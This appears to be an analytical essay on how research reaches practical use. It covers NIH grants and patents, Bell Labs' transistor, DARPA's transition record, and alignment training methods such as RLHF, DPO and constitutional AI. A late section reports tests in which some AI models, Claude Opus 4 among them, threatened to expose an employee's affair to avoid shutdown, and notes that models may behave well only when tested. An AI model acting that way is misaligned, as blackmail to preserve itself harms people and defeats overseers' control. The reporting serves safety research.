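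The measure gives a positive result for 96% of patents, so it cannot separate science-based inventions from others very well, and the use of a term like "polypropylene" is weak evidence that an inventor drew on the original chemistry. The count of phrases per patent is more useful than the yes-or-no version. The method also found that 43% of the phrases that appear in both patents and papers appeared in a patent first. One was interleukin-7, an immune-system protein that the company Immunex described in a 1988 patent application and that 997 scientific papers have since discussed. A forward trace that starts only from papers would not count discoveries like this one as contributions from research.

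### Whether grants lead to patents

Funders choose grants rather than citations, so it is more useful to start from a list of grants. In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat looked for patents connected with each of 365,380 grants, almost all of those that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007.

| Link between a grant and a patent | Any life-science patent | Patent on a marketed drug |
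|---|---|---|
| The patent acknowledges the grant directly | 8.4% of grants | Under 1% |
| A private company's patent cites a paper from the grant | 31% of grants | 5% |

Most of the connection between research and patents therefore comes from companies reading published papers. Governments that count only universities' own patents will miss most of it.

Li and colleagues then compared basic and applied grants, using several definitions because there is no agreed way to separate the two. Companies' patents cited papers from 35% of the grants whose summaries mentioned a disease and 30% of those that did not. Grants for research on patients had almost the same rate as other grants. Grants for research on simple organisms such as bacteria, with no disease focus, had almost as high a rate as those for research on more complex animals. Grants without a disease focus took longer to be cited in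 patents on marketed drugs but reached a similar rate.

These results support neither Hindsight nor TRACES. They don't suggest that basic grants are wasteful or that they are the hidden source of most progress. The measures are crude, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and a grant that merely mentions a disease may be quite basic, which would make any real difference look smaller.

The near-equality also seems to conflict with Hutchins and colleagues, who found that human-focused papers were twice as likely as fundamental ones to receive a clinical citation. The difference probably comes mostly from which use of research each study counted. A company can patent a molecule or a laboratory method based on work in bacteria, whereas someone planning a trial will mainly consult earlier studies of people.

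None of this shows that the grants caused the patents. The NIH may fund subjects that are already promising, and companies may invest in them for the same reason. Without the grant, a company might have paid for the research itself, in which case the patents would count as adoption but not as counterfactual adoption.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used the NIH's funding rules to get around this problem. Committees organised by scientific topic score and rank the applications, but the money belongs to institutes mostly organised by disease, such as the National Cancer Institute. Each institute must fund its applications in order of committee rank until its budget runs out.

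This makes funding partly a matter of luck. A cancer application that comes eighth in a weak committee is funded ahead of one that comes ninth in a strong committee, even if the second has the better raw score. In their working paper, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) give an invented example with two areas of cancer research, cell signalling and tumour physiology. Close to the cut-off, both have the same number of applications, with the same average scores and ranks. Cell signalling still receives $6 million and tumour physiology $4 million. The $2 million difference comes from the other applications that each committee happened to be ranking, not from how promising either area is.

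In the real data, they looked at the 25 applications on each side of every institute's cut-off, then tested whether areas with larger windfalls later had more patents from private companies. To allow for research that companies would have paid for anyway, they counted all patents related to an area, including those that cited no NIH-funded work. If public money had only replaced private money, this total would not have risen.

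An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to about 2.7 additional patents (the revised working paper had estimated 2.3), or roughly one for every two to three grants. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address. A study limited to the intended use, as the 101-article study was, could therefore miss much of what research contributes.

The estimate is for applications near the cut-off, so it may not hold for the strongest ones, which the NIH would have funded anyway. But borderline applications are the right ones to study for a funder deciding whether to spend slightly more or less. The larger weakness is that a patent is not yet a treatment, and a few patents are worth far more than most others. Still, unlike the citation counts, this result is evidence that research funding changed what companies did. Azoulay and colleagues could obtain it only because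 the NIH had kept the scores of rejected applications.

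## How Bell Labs and DARPA moved research into use

Patent records can show that a company used a piece of research, but they give little idea of how the research got there. Two American institutions, Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), are the usual examples of how to move research into use well. Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network for much of the twentieth century. DARPA, which the US government set up in 1958, pays outside teams to develop new military technology. AT&T had everything a new device needed inside one company, whereas DARPA has no laboratories, factories or troops of its own and has to find somebody else to take over whatever it produces.

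### Research, factory and customer in one company

AT&T owned most of the local telephone companies, the long-distance lines between them, and Western Electric, which made their equipment. AT&T and Western Electric jointly owned Bell Labs. Regulators set telephone rates to cover AT&T's costs and a reasonable profit, so the company could recover its research spending through customers' bills. It also had little competition, so it could wait for results.

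Bell Labs' research staff studied physics, materials and mathematics that might matter to communication, and had considerable freedom to choose their problems. Systems engineers kept track of the research and the telephone network. They worked out what a new device would cost, what it would save and whether it would work with existing equipment, and advised on which ideas deserved development. Development engineers then designed a version that a factory could make and that would last for decades. Western Electric made it, the telephone companies installed it, and reports of faults went back to the engineers.

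Systems engineering is the least familiar of these jobs and may have been the most important for moving research into use. AT&T paid a group of people to know both what a telephone exchange needed and what physics was about to make possible, since physicists and exchange managers rarely know both.

The transistor began with such a need. The telephone network amplified signals with vacuum tubes, which ran hot and burned out, and connected calls with mechanical switches, which were slow and wore out. Mervin Kelly, the Labs' director of research before the war, wanted an electronic replacement, and in 1945 the Labs set up a group to study the physics of solids. This was use-inspired basic research in Stokes's sense, although the use was years away.

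### The transistor's route into the network

In December 1947 John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, two members of the group, pressed two closely spaced gold contacts against a piece of germanium. They found that a small signal at one contact could control a larger one at the other. Their device, the point-contact transistor, could amplify signals as a vacuum tube did, but without a heated cathode. Heating the cathode took 0.5 to 5 watts in most tubes, according to Bell Laboratories Record (1958), the Labs' own journal. A thousand tubes would therefore use 500 to 5,000 watts for heating alone.

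| Date | Step | Years since the invention |
|---|---|---|
| December 1947 | Bardeen and Brattain demonstrate the point-contact transistor | 0 |
| 1951 | Bell Labs learns to purify germanium and grow large single crystals, and announces the junction transistor | About 4 |
| 1952 | Western Electric starts putting point-contact transistors into long-distance switching equipment | About 5 |
| 1954 | Transistors help to route long-distance calls and amplify signals on a line in Georgia | About 6 |
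| 1965 | The first electronic central office opens | About 18 |

The first slow step was learning to make transistors well. Early ones varied a great deal because each depended on fine wires touching a crystal whose purity nobody could yet control. The electrical engineer Jack Morton led the development programme. The Computer History Museum's *1952* credits the programme with fostering zone refining, which purifies a bar of germanium by moving a narrow molten zone along it to sweep the impurities to one end. Morton's engineers also developed ways to form a transistor's internal junctions, prepare its surfaces and attach metal leads. According to PBS's *The Point-Contact Transistor's (Only) Moment of Glory* (1999), Bell Labs did not decide until 1952 that it could make point-contact transistors cheaply and efficiently enough for the telephone system.

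Accounts differ about when the telephone network first used transistors. PBS gives 1952, when Western Electric began to build them into its switching equipment, while IEEE-USA InSight gives 1954 and names the card translator, a device that routed long-distance calls automatically. A Bell System advertisement from the late 1950s says only that the first use was in direct distance dialling. These accounts may not conflict much, since a factory can start building equipment well before it enters service.

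The card translator was partly mechanical. According to a Bell text reproduced by SMECC, a museum of communications and computing, each metal card had punched holes that encoded instructions for reaching one area. When a call arrived, the machine moved the right card so that light shone through its holes onto a bank of phototransistors, which signalled the switches to set up the best connection. In the same year, AT&T put its first transistorised repeater, an amplifier that boosts a signal partway along a line, into operation at Americus, Georgia. Even AT&T relied on some outside research. According to the Telephone Museum, the US Bureau of Standards had originally developed the process used to make the repeater's printed circuit boards.

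The slowest step, replacing mechanical telephone switches, came after these first uses. An engineer could replace a tube in an amplifier with a transistor fairly directly, but an electronic exchange needed new circuits, new memory and a stored program to control them, and it had to be at least as reliable as the switches it replaced. AT&T's list of milestones, printed in the Christian Science Monitor, dates the first electronic central office to 1965. The transistor's translation lag was therefore about 5 years to its first use and 18 years to the job Kelly had wanted it for.

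Most of the work also came after the discovery. The *Record* describes the inventors as a small team in a basic research programme, but by 1958 almost a third of the Labs' work for the Bell System went into building a communications technology around the transistor and applying it in new equipment. This proportion should worry anyone who budgets for a discovery and assumes that putting it to use will cost little.

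The point-contact transistor, which AT&T adopted first, didn't last. The junction transistor, which William Shockley had devised soon after the original invention, was easier to manufacture and use. The point-contact version hardly reached the market outside Western Electric's equipment and some hearing aids. Someone tracing its adoption would record a success in 1952 and an abandoned design a few years later, although the underlying research was by then more useful than ever.

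AT&T also relied on other companies to improve the transistor. It held a meeting for military users in September 1951 and another on manufacturing techniques in April 1952, which over 100 people attended. Morton favoured sharing because AT&T could benefit from advances made elsewhere. The company also had a legal motive, because the government had filed an antitrust suit against it in 1949. Licensees found other ways to make transistors that improved performance and reduced cost, according to the Computer History Museum's *Inventing the Transistor*. They also took transistors into markets that AT&T did not serve, starting with a hearing aid in 1952.

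### A transistor that Bell Labs left to others

Around 1960 Mohamed Atalla and Dawon Kahng, also at Bell Labs, built another kind of transistor, the metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistor. It has a metal plate separated from the silicon underneath by a thin insulating layer of oxide, and the voltage on the plate controls the current in the silicon. It was simple to make and suited to chips with many transistors. Nearly all computer chips now use MOS transistors.

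Bell Labs did little with the MOS transistor at first. Early versions were slow and unstable, and telephone equipment had to run for decades without attention. RCA, Fairchild and other companies did much of the work of turning the device into a product. AT&T also had less reason than they did to care about computers, because its 1956 antitrust settlement confined it to regulated communications.

A systems engineer who asked whether the MOS transistor would improve the telephone network soon had good reason to say no, although the same kind of question had helped the first transistor. An organisation that judges research by the needs of its own product will probably be quick to use research that meets those needs but take longer to see the value of other research.

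### Why large companies did less research

The 1984 break-up of AT&T separated Bell Labs from the local telephone companies, whose customers had indirectly paid for its research. Laboratories at other large companies shrank too. The economist Ashish Arora explains why in *The New Architecture of American Innovation*, an interview published by Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. He and Sharon Belenzon argue that it became less profitable for companies to pay for science themselves, even though science did not become less valuable.

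The growth of universities was one reason. When General Electric opened its laboratory in 1900, very few academic scientists knew which materials would make good light bulb filaments. After the Second World War, federal money and rising enrolments produced a large supply of academic research and trained scientists that companies could draw on. Military and space procurement, which had helped corporate laboratories develop technologies from the laser to the microprocessor, also fell in some sectors after the Cold War.

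Greater international competition made it easier for rivals to benefit from a company's discoveries. Companies also narrowed their range of products, which left them with fewer ways to use an unexpected result. According to Arora, antitrust cases encouraged dominant companies to look for new markets but could also reduce the profits that paid for long-term research.

In the system that replaced the old laboratories, universities do much of the science, start-ups look for applications, and large companies buy the start-ups or sell the products. Arora thinks this works well for drugs and software but less well for materials such as carbon nanofibres. Their manufacturing problems depend on whether the customer wants a spacecraft part or an aircraft part, and a start-up may run out of money before it finds out. He also doubts that a start-up could have built Google's machine translation, which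 needed linguists, software engineers, database designers and people to design a new chip.

In *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) found that patents had become less likely to cite novel science, and that this decline was correlated with large companies' withdrawal from science, especially physical science. Citations rose in fields that venture-backed start-ups had entered, but these were mostly life sciences and information technology. Both large companies and start-ups had neglected chemicals and materials science.

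Causation may run partly the other way, because companies have good reason to leave a field whose new results are hard to use. Arora and colleagues measure withdrawal by counting companies' publications, so a company that keeps its research secret would look the same as one that has stopped doing research. Patents would also have fewer of its papers to cite. Similarly, a fall in an AI developer's published safety research could mean that it has stopped doing the research or that it is keeping it secret.

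Arora's most useful point for alignment research concerns absorptive capacity, economists' term for a company's ability to recognise and use outside research. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that companies acquire this ability by doing research themselves. If they are right, a company that closes its laboratory loses the laboratory's results and much of its ability to judge outside research.

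### How DARPA passes on what it funds

DARPA gives most of the responsibility to its programme managers. *The DARPA Model* summarises the literature on how they work. They serve for three to five years, gather ideas from the technical community, design programmes and decide what to fund. Outside organisations do all the research under contract. DARPA pays for short early tests of promising ideas and is willing to end projects that do not perform.

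Short terms for programme managers bring in people with fresh knowledge, who have little time to build a comfortable career in the agency. But a manager who spends a year designing a programme and three years running it may leave just as users become interested in the technology, and the next manager will usually have other ideas to pursue.

Transition is the US defence term for moving a technology from a research programme to a user. A weapons programme might add the technology to its design, a military laboratory might develop it further, or a contractor might sell it commercially. The receiving organisation needs money and staff for this work. The armed services plan their budgets about two years ahead, so they may have to commit before DARPA's results are complete.

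Stealth aircraft are an example of research moving successfully into use. In the 1970s DARPA paid for work on aircraft shapes that reflect little radar energy back to its source. The Air Force shared the cost of two small test aircraft, called Have Blue, and the first of them flew in 1977. The Air Force then took over and bought the F-117, which entered service in 1983. By the time DARPA had shown that the idea worked, the Air Force already had money invested in it and people who understood it.

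### What auditors could learn about transition

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers the 150 programmes that DARPA successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. GAO concluded that DARPA had some success in moving technology into use, but GAO could not report a reliable rate because DARPA had defined and assessed these outcomes inconsistently, partly due to weak tracking procedures.

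Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of the 150 technologies entered weapons programmes, another 45 went to military laboratories for further research, and 15 more became commercial products. The transition rate is 20% if only weapons programmes count, 50% if laboratories also count, and 60% if commercial products count too. Two offices using different definitions could correctly report different rates. Counts of adopted alignment research have the same problem if one developer includes experiments and another includes only what it has released.

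GAO also examined a random sample of 10 programmes and identified four factors that contributed to transition:

- There was military or commercial demand for the technology.
- The programme belonged to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest.
- The programme's staff worked actively with potential users.
- The programme achieved clearly defined technical goals.

GAO considered the first two factors the most important, and they were generally visible when a programme started. Funders might therefore be able to use them to judge the chance of success before spending money. But the sample was only 10 programmes. If 5 of the 10 had transitioned, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from 24% to 76%. The auditors also knew each programme's outcome when they assessed its start, and demand is easier to see in early documents when people later bought the product.

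Like the traces of weapons, the sample left out projects that ended early, so it cannot show how often strong demand accompanied failure.

GAO found that DARPA gave creating radically new technology priority over transition, the work of moving technology into use. Programme managers received limited training in transition, and periodic reviews did not regularly examine their transition plans. DARPA also mostly stayed out of the Department of Defense's special transition programmes because it found their requirements hard to meet within three to five years. GAO recommended that DARPA regularly assess transition plans, provide more training and share technical data more widely.

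The Department refused, arguing that DARPA's director already discussed transition with managers from the first briefing onwards, and that training tailored to each programme suited people on short terms better than a general course. GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented. The Department may have been right about the training, but its answer does not supply the missing rate. If DARPA does not record outcomes consistently, neither GAO nor the Department can tell whether the existing approach works.

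### Why a high transition rate can be a bad sign

Other defence programmes do report rates, and some are much higher than one would expect of DARPA. They begin with different technology.

| Programmes | What they start with | Reported transition |
|---|---|---|
| Transition programmes that GAO reviewed in 2013 | Mostly fairly mature technology, ready for final development and demonstration | Over 70% of projects on average |
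| Rapid Innovation Program, reviewed in 2015 | Contractors' proposals that answer military needs | 50% of 44 projects |
| DARPA programmes completed in 2010–2014 | Radically new technology | No reliable rate for the 150 programmes |

The programmes in the 2013 review had committed about $7.9 billion over three fiscal years. GAO calculated the figure of over 70% by averaging what the programmes themselves reported, so it depends on how they defined success.

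The Rapid Innovation Program pays contractors to finish technologies that the military might soon use. GAO found that its projects did better when they started with mature technology and a committed military user. Half of 44 projects had reached a user, but GAO counted 52 that were due for completion by July 2014. If the 44 were the finished projects among those 52, and none of the other 8 had reached a user, the rate for all the projects due would be 42%.

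Some delays had ordinary causes. Nextgov's *Many Projects in Pentagon’s Emerging Tech Program Still Stuck in Development* (2015) mentions a Navy project to filter out interference in military radios, which needed more money, and one to improve torpedoes in shallow water, which needed more testing. Both might have reached users later. A rate calculated soon after projects end will understate how many eventually succeed, especially among the difficult ones.

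GAO wanted the Department to set a transition goal for the program. The Department objected that a goal would make it less flexible, according to the full GAO report. The objection has some merit. Suppose one manager funds ten projects that each have a 70% chance of transition and are worth 1 if they succeed, and another funds ten that each have a 10% chance and are worth 20. The first can expect seven transitions worth 7 in total, and the second can expect one worth 20. A funder who compares only the rates will promote the first manager, and others will copy that manager's choices.

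A high transition rate may also come from projects that needed little help. If the Navy has already decided to buy a device, funding its final tests will almost certainly lead to a transition. But the Navy might have paid for the tests anyway, in which case the funding led to little additional adoption. Partly for this reason, user commitment predicts transition well but is a poor guide to how much difference the funding made.

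### Where the ARPA model suits

Other agencies have copied DARPA, including ARPA-E, which funds energy research. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, ask where this "ARPA model" is likely to work. In their view, its main features are a flexible organisation and programme directors with authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively. Directors do not have to fund the proposals with the best average review scores, so they can back an idea that most reviewers dislike.

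They think the model suits research with a practical mission, on early-stage technologies, in a field where good ideas have trouble reaching the people who could use them. Technologies often improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near their limits, so their performance over time follows an S-shaped curve. The model is meant for the start of the curve, when a modest amount of money can show whether a technology is worth pursuing.

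The DARPA model is a poor fit for research that nobody can connect to a goal, because a director then has no basis for setting milestones or ending projects. It also adds little in a mature industry where companies already know what to improve and have the money to do it. Sometimes manufacturing costs, regulation or a lack of customers keep a technology out of use, and another successful prototype will not change that. ARPA-E faces this problem more than DARPA does, because the Department of Energy does not buy power stations the way the Department of Defense buys aircraft.

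Parts of alignment research look suitable by these criteria. Methods for monitoring a model's internal states were recently at an early stage of development, and a director could set a measurable target for them. Ordinary post-training looks less suitable because developers already spend heavily on making models follow instructions. Formal theory of agents has a mission but few agreed milestones, so a director might be unable to tell a failing project from one that needs another ten years.

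### Remembered successes and forgotten failures

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) credits DARPA research with contributions to precision-guided missiles, stealth, the internet and personal electronics. This list is short compared with the number of programmes. At the 2010–2014 rate, DARPA would have completed about 1,800 programmes in 60 years, and ten or twenty famous successes would be about 1% of them. Those successes might still justify the whole budget, given what the internet is worth, but we can learn little from them about how a typical programme ends or which management practices help.

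DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which is less famous than the agency's successes, spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence between 1983 and 1993. It did not deliver the integrated military systems it had promised, even though it had the same kind of managers and contracts as the successes. Historians know more about the programmes that DARPA chose to publicise, and managers speak more freely about them, so even careful case studies tend to describe an unrepresentative part of the agency's work.

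AT&T's research, manufacturing and operations staff worked closely together, but the company still had failures that involved all of them. In 1970 it launched the Picturephone, a video telephone, in Pittsburgh, and hardly anybody wanted one. Bell Labs also spent decades on hollow metal tubes for carrying long-distance calls, which optical fibre made unnecessary before they went into wide use. Close contact may have made the Picturephone failure worse, because AT&T could take a product from the laboratory to the market without an outside buyer testing the idea.

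Tracing programmes forward from their start avoids choosing cases by their fame. The Potomac Institute's DARPA-funded *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001) includes a study of the programmes that began in fiscal year 1991, though ten years is a short time to judge them. A similar study of the transistor and other inventions of its time would have looked disappointing after ten years, in 1957, when AT&T's electronic exchange was still eight years away.

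### Safety teams inside AI companies

A safety team at a frontier developer resembles Bell Labs in several ways. It can try a method on the company's own models, talk to the people who train them and help put the result into a released system without negotiating a contract. Some of its members do something like systems engineering when they work out whether an activation probe is accurate enough, and uses little enough compute, to run on every request. The team also gives the company absorptive capacity. If Cohen and Levinthal's argument carries over to AI, a developer that cut its safety team would also use less of the safety research done elsewhere.

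The comparison with AI developers fails most seriously over who bears the losses when something goes wrong. AT&T owned the exchanges, the lines and even the telephones in people's homes, and it paid for repairs, so research that made equipment more reliable saved it money. An AI developer suffers when its product damages its reputation or drives customers away, but much of the harm from a misaligned system could fall on other people. The developer therefore has a stronger commercial incentive to pursue research that makes a model useful than research that prevents rare or distant harms.

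AT&T also had a monopoly, unlike AI developers, so it could take 18 years to get from the transistor to an electronic exchange with little risk that a rival would open one first. An AI developer that delays a model to add a safety method may lose customers, so methods with a high safety tax face more resistance than they would in a monopoly. But developers replace their models far more often than AT&T replaced its exchanges, and copying software costs almost nothing. A method that fits existing training could reach users within months, so the transistor's timetable is a poor guide to how long alignment research will take to reach deployed systems.

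AT&T could also tell fairly easily whether a component worked, because a bad transistor distorted the signal or stopped conducting. But a model that has learned to behave well only during tests may pass the same checks as a safe one, so a developer could use an alignment method for years without knowing whether it worked.

AT&T neglected the MOS transistor, which did not suit its existing network. A safety team may similarly neglect research on systems its company has not yet built. Outside funders have a clear reason to support that work, provided someone will take it over later.

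### Outside funders of alignment research

Governments and philanthropies that fund alignment research are in much the same position as DARPA. They have money and can choose ambitious projects, but they rely on outside teams to do the work and on a developer to use it. AI companies help fund the Alignment Project, so at least some possible users are involved from the start. GAO's findings suggest that this should help move the research into use.

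DARPA has a large advantage over these funders because it belongs to the same department as its main customers. The Secretary of Defense can order a service to cooperate, and the services have budgets for buying what DARPA develops. A philanthropy has no such authority over developers. If one developer declines, the philanthropy can ask only a few others, and all of them may decline for the same commercial reasons.

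Defence contractors can obtain security clearances and work with the aircraft or radios that their technology is meant to improve, but many alignment researchers outside the companies also lack access to the internal states and training data of the most capable models. They test their methods on smaller or openly available models, and the developer then has to check whether the results hold on its own models. This work is closer to Morton's development programme than to installing a finished part, and a grant for the original research will rarely pay for it.

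Funders could respond by supporting only research that a developer has already asked for. This would probably raise their transition rate, for the same reasons that mature technology raises it in defence. It would also move them towards work developers might have paid for themselves, and away from risks that do not yet harm the companies. A DARPA manager can often identify a military need before any service has asked for the technology, but can also expect the services to want it once it works.

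Governments can sometimes create demand where the market does not. Arora points to Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government acted as a "buyer of first resort" for mRNA vaccines and so attracted private investment. Governments do not buy enough AI to do this for every safety method, but they could make a safeguard a condition of their contracts or require it by law. Developers would then have a reason to adopt research that their customers had not asked for.

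## Training methods traced from paper to product

Post-training is where developers do most to shape a model's behaviour, so it gives alignment research a direct route into products. Several post-training methods are relatively easy to trace back from product to research because their first paper and first release are both known. However, tracing backward from products finds only the methods that succeeded. Debate, a training method proposed in 2018, is a useful comparison because two of its three authors had also helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most widely used method.

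### Human feedback, from simulated robots to ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Somebody has to specify the reward, which is easy for a video game with a score and hard for a task like scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed learning the reward from people's judgements, partly because they worried that an AI would satisfy a badly written reward without doing what people wanted.

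People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the better clip. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. It gives each clip a total reward. If the totals are *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ), which depends only on the difference between the totals. Totals of 3 and 2 give a probability of 73%.

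The loss measures how wrong the prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. In this example the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if the person chose the second. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss over all the comparisons. Meanwhile, the robot trains to earn as much predicted reward as it can, and people compare clips of its new behaviour.

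People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues cite ten earlier papers, from 2011 to 2016, on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and the formula for the probabilities dates from 1952. They describe their contribution as making the approach work with deep neural networks and much more complex behaviour.

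OpenAI researchers then used human feedback to train language models to continue text in a given style and to write summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to requests of almost any kind. The result was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model. A team of 40 contractors provided the human judgements, and the training had three steps:

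1. GPT-3 learned to imitate answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. A ranking of four answers supplies six pairwise comparisons.
3. The model from the first step practised on about 31,000 more prompts, and the reward model scored its answers.

A reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people have judged, so a language model that drifts too far during the third step can produce strange answers that score well but that nobody would like. To limit this drift, training subtracts a penalty of β × ln(*p* ÷ *p*₀) from each score. Here *p* is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, *p*₀ is the probability it gave before the third step, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

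Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely at first, with rewards of 1 and 0. When β is 1, the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives the better answer a probability of 73%. That probability rises to 88% when β is 0.5 and to over 99.99% when β is 0.1. A low β therefore makes the language model follow the reward model closely, including its mistakes, while a high β leaves the language model much as it was.

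Contractors who compared the models' answers preferred those from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% compared with 41%). It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of bias. Ouyang and colleagues note that they aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

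OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to want this, since a model over 100 times smaller is much cheaper to run. The work was also close to the product from early on, as most of the prompts came from people trying earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website.

The date of first use depends on whether one counts models trained without the full reinforcement learning step. OpenAI announced in January 2022 that InstructGPT models had become the default for developers who paid to use its models, which gives a lag of about four years and seven months. But according to OpenAI's later index of its models, the versions sold at that time were trained to imitate human demonstrations and highly rated answers. The first model in the index trained with the full reinforcement learning step came out in November 2022, in the same week as ChatGPT, which gives a lag of about five years and five months.

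Developers have kept using the method since. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes human-feedback training as standard on current models, which puts it at adoption level 4. Its counterfactual adoption is harder to judge. There were ten earlier papers and a large commercial reward, so someone else would probably have developed it, though perhaps a few years later.

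### A university method that open-weight developers took up

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is awkward to run because engineers have to train a separate reward model and then keep the reinforcement learning stable. In May 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which avoids both tasks. It trains the language model directly on the same human comparisons, in a single stage, and keeps the same penalty for drifting from the original model.

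DPO relies on the trade-off in the two-answer example, where the rewards and β determine the ideal probability of each answer. DPO reverses this calculation, working out rewards from probabilities. If a trained model gives an answer probability *p* and the original model gave it *p*₀, the implied reward is β × ln(*p* ÷ *p*₀), plus an amount that is the same for every answer to that prompt. That amount cancels out when two answers are compared. Engineers can therefore use the language model as its own reward model and apply the pairwise loss to it directly.

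For example, suppose β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The implied rewards are about 0.35 and −0.35. The difference of about 0.69 means the model now predicts the person's choice with probability two-thirds, up from one-half before training.

The French company Mistral reported using DPO for the chat version of its Mixtral model in December 2023, about seven months after the DPO paper appeared. Meta reported using it for Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 that July, so DPO also reached level 4. Both companies made their models' weights available to download. Variants of DPO soon followed. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, mentions one that needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer instead of a comparison between answers.

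DPO is the clearest case here of a method that moved from a university into products. Two advantages that many outside methods lack helped it. It saved developers work, and its derivation is the same for a model of any size, so they had less reason to doubt that the result would carry over to their own models. A university finding about how one small model misbehaves has neither advantage.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model towards whatever the comparisons in its data favour, so whether its use counts as alignment research reaching a product depends on that data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) followed the published DPO recipe for OLMo 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. Of their 270,000 comparisons, 26,000 (just under 10%) were safety examples.

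### Constitutional AI at Anthropic

Training a model to be harmless with human feedback requires people to read and compare many unpleasant answers. In December 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method that gives most of that work to a model. People write a list of principles, the "constitution". The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Anthropic trains a reward model on these choices and then continues as in human-feedback training. It still used human judgements of helpfulness.

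Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and described it as trained with this method. The three-month lag understates how long the transfer took, because Anthropic's own researchers developed the method and published it late in the process. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want the method. Comparisons by a model are cheaper than comparisons by people, and, as Dung and Mai point out, AI feedback could extend to more data and harder tasks.

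In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains why Claude should act in certain ways. Anthropic wrote it for its mainline, general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The company also gave up its copyright in the text, so other developers may use it without permission.

The new constitution also has a larger role in training than the 2022 principles did. Those principles mainly helped a model judge answers, whereas Anthropic now also trains Claude on documents about the constitution. The Hindsight teams faced a question similar to whether the 2022 paper deserves credit for this when a new weapon shared parts with its predecessor.

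### How a blackmail test changed Claude's training

The best-documented recent case began in 2025, when Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, the model had access to company emails showing that the employee about to shut it down was having an affair. Some models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic tried to fix this. They think the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, while the test gave the model tools and left it to act alone. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on what it learned from its original training data, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs.

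Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku-class models, which are smaller than Opus. Sonnet 4 misbehaved at an average rate of 22% on three tests. Training it on thousands of similar dilemmas, with examples in which the assistant behaves well, reduced this rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, and to about 1% with a larger set of examples.

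In a quite different set of examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these examples worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

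Training on documents also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on texts about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably, none written to resemble the tests, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a Haiku-class model, the improvement from constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results come from models that were already old when Anthropic published them in May 2026. But Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic applied these techniques to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, which puts the techniques at level 4. Opus 4.5 never misbehaved on the agentic misalignment tests. However, Anthropic improved other parts of its training at the same time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from the methods in the paper.

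Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, about six months before the paper, so the method was in use before it was published. A researcher who looked for it only in products released after the paper would get the date of its first use wrong. The case also fits the comparison between safety teams and Bell Labs, since Anthropic's researchers develop the methods, environments and datasets for training Claude, according to the company's *Alignment* page.

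One of the less successful methods also reached customers. As of May 2026, Anthropic had used the test-like dilemmas to train only two production models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. Anthropic soon switched to a better method.

### Deliberative alignment at OpenAI

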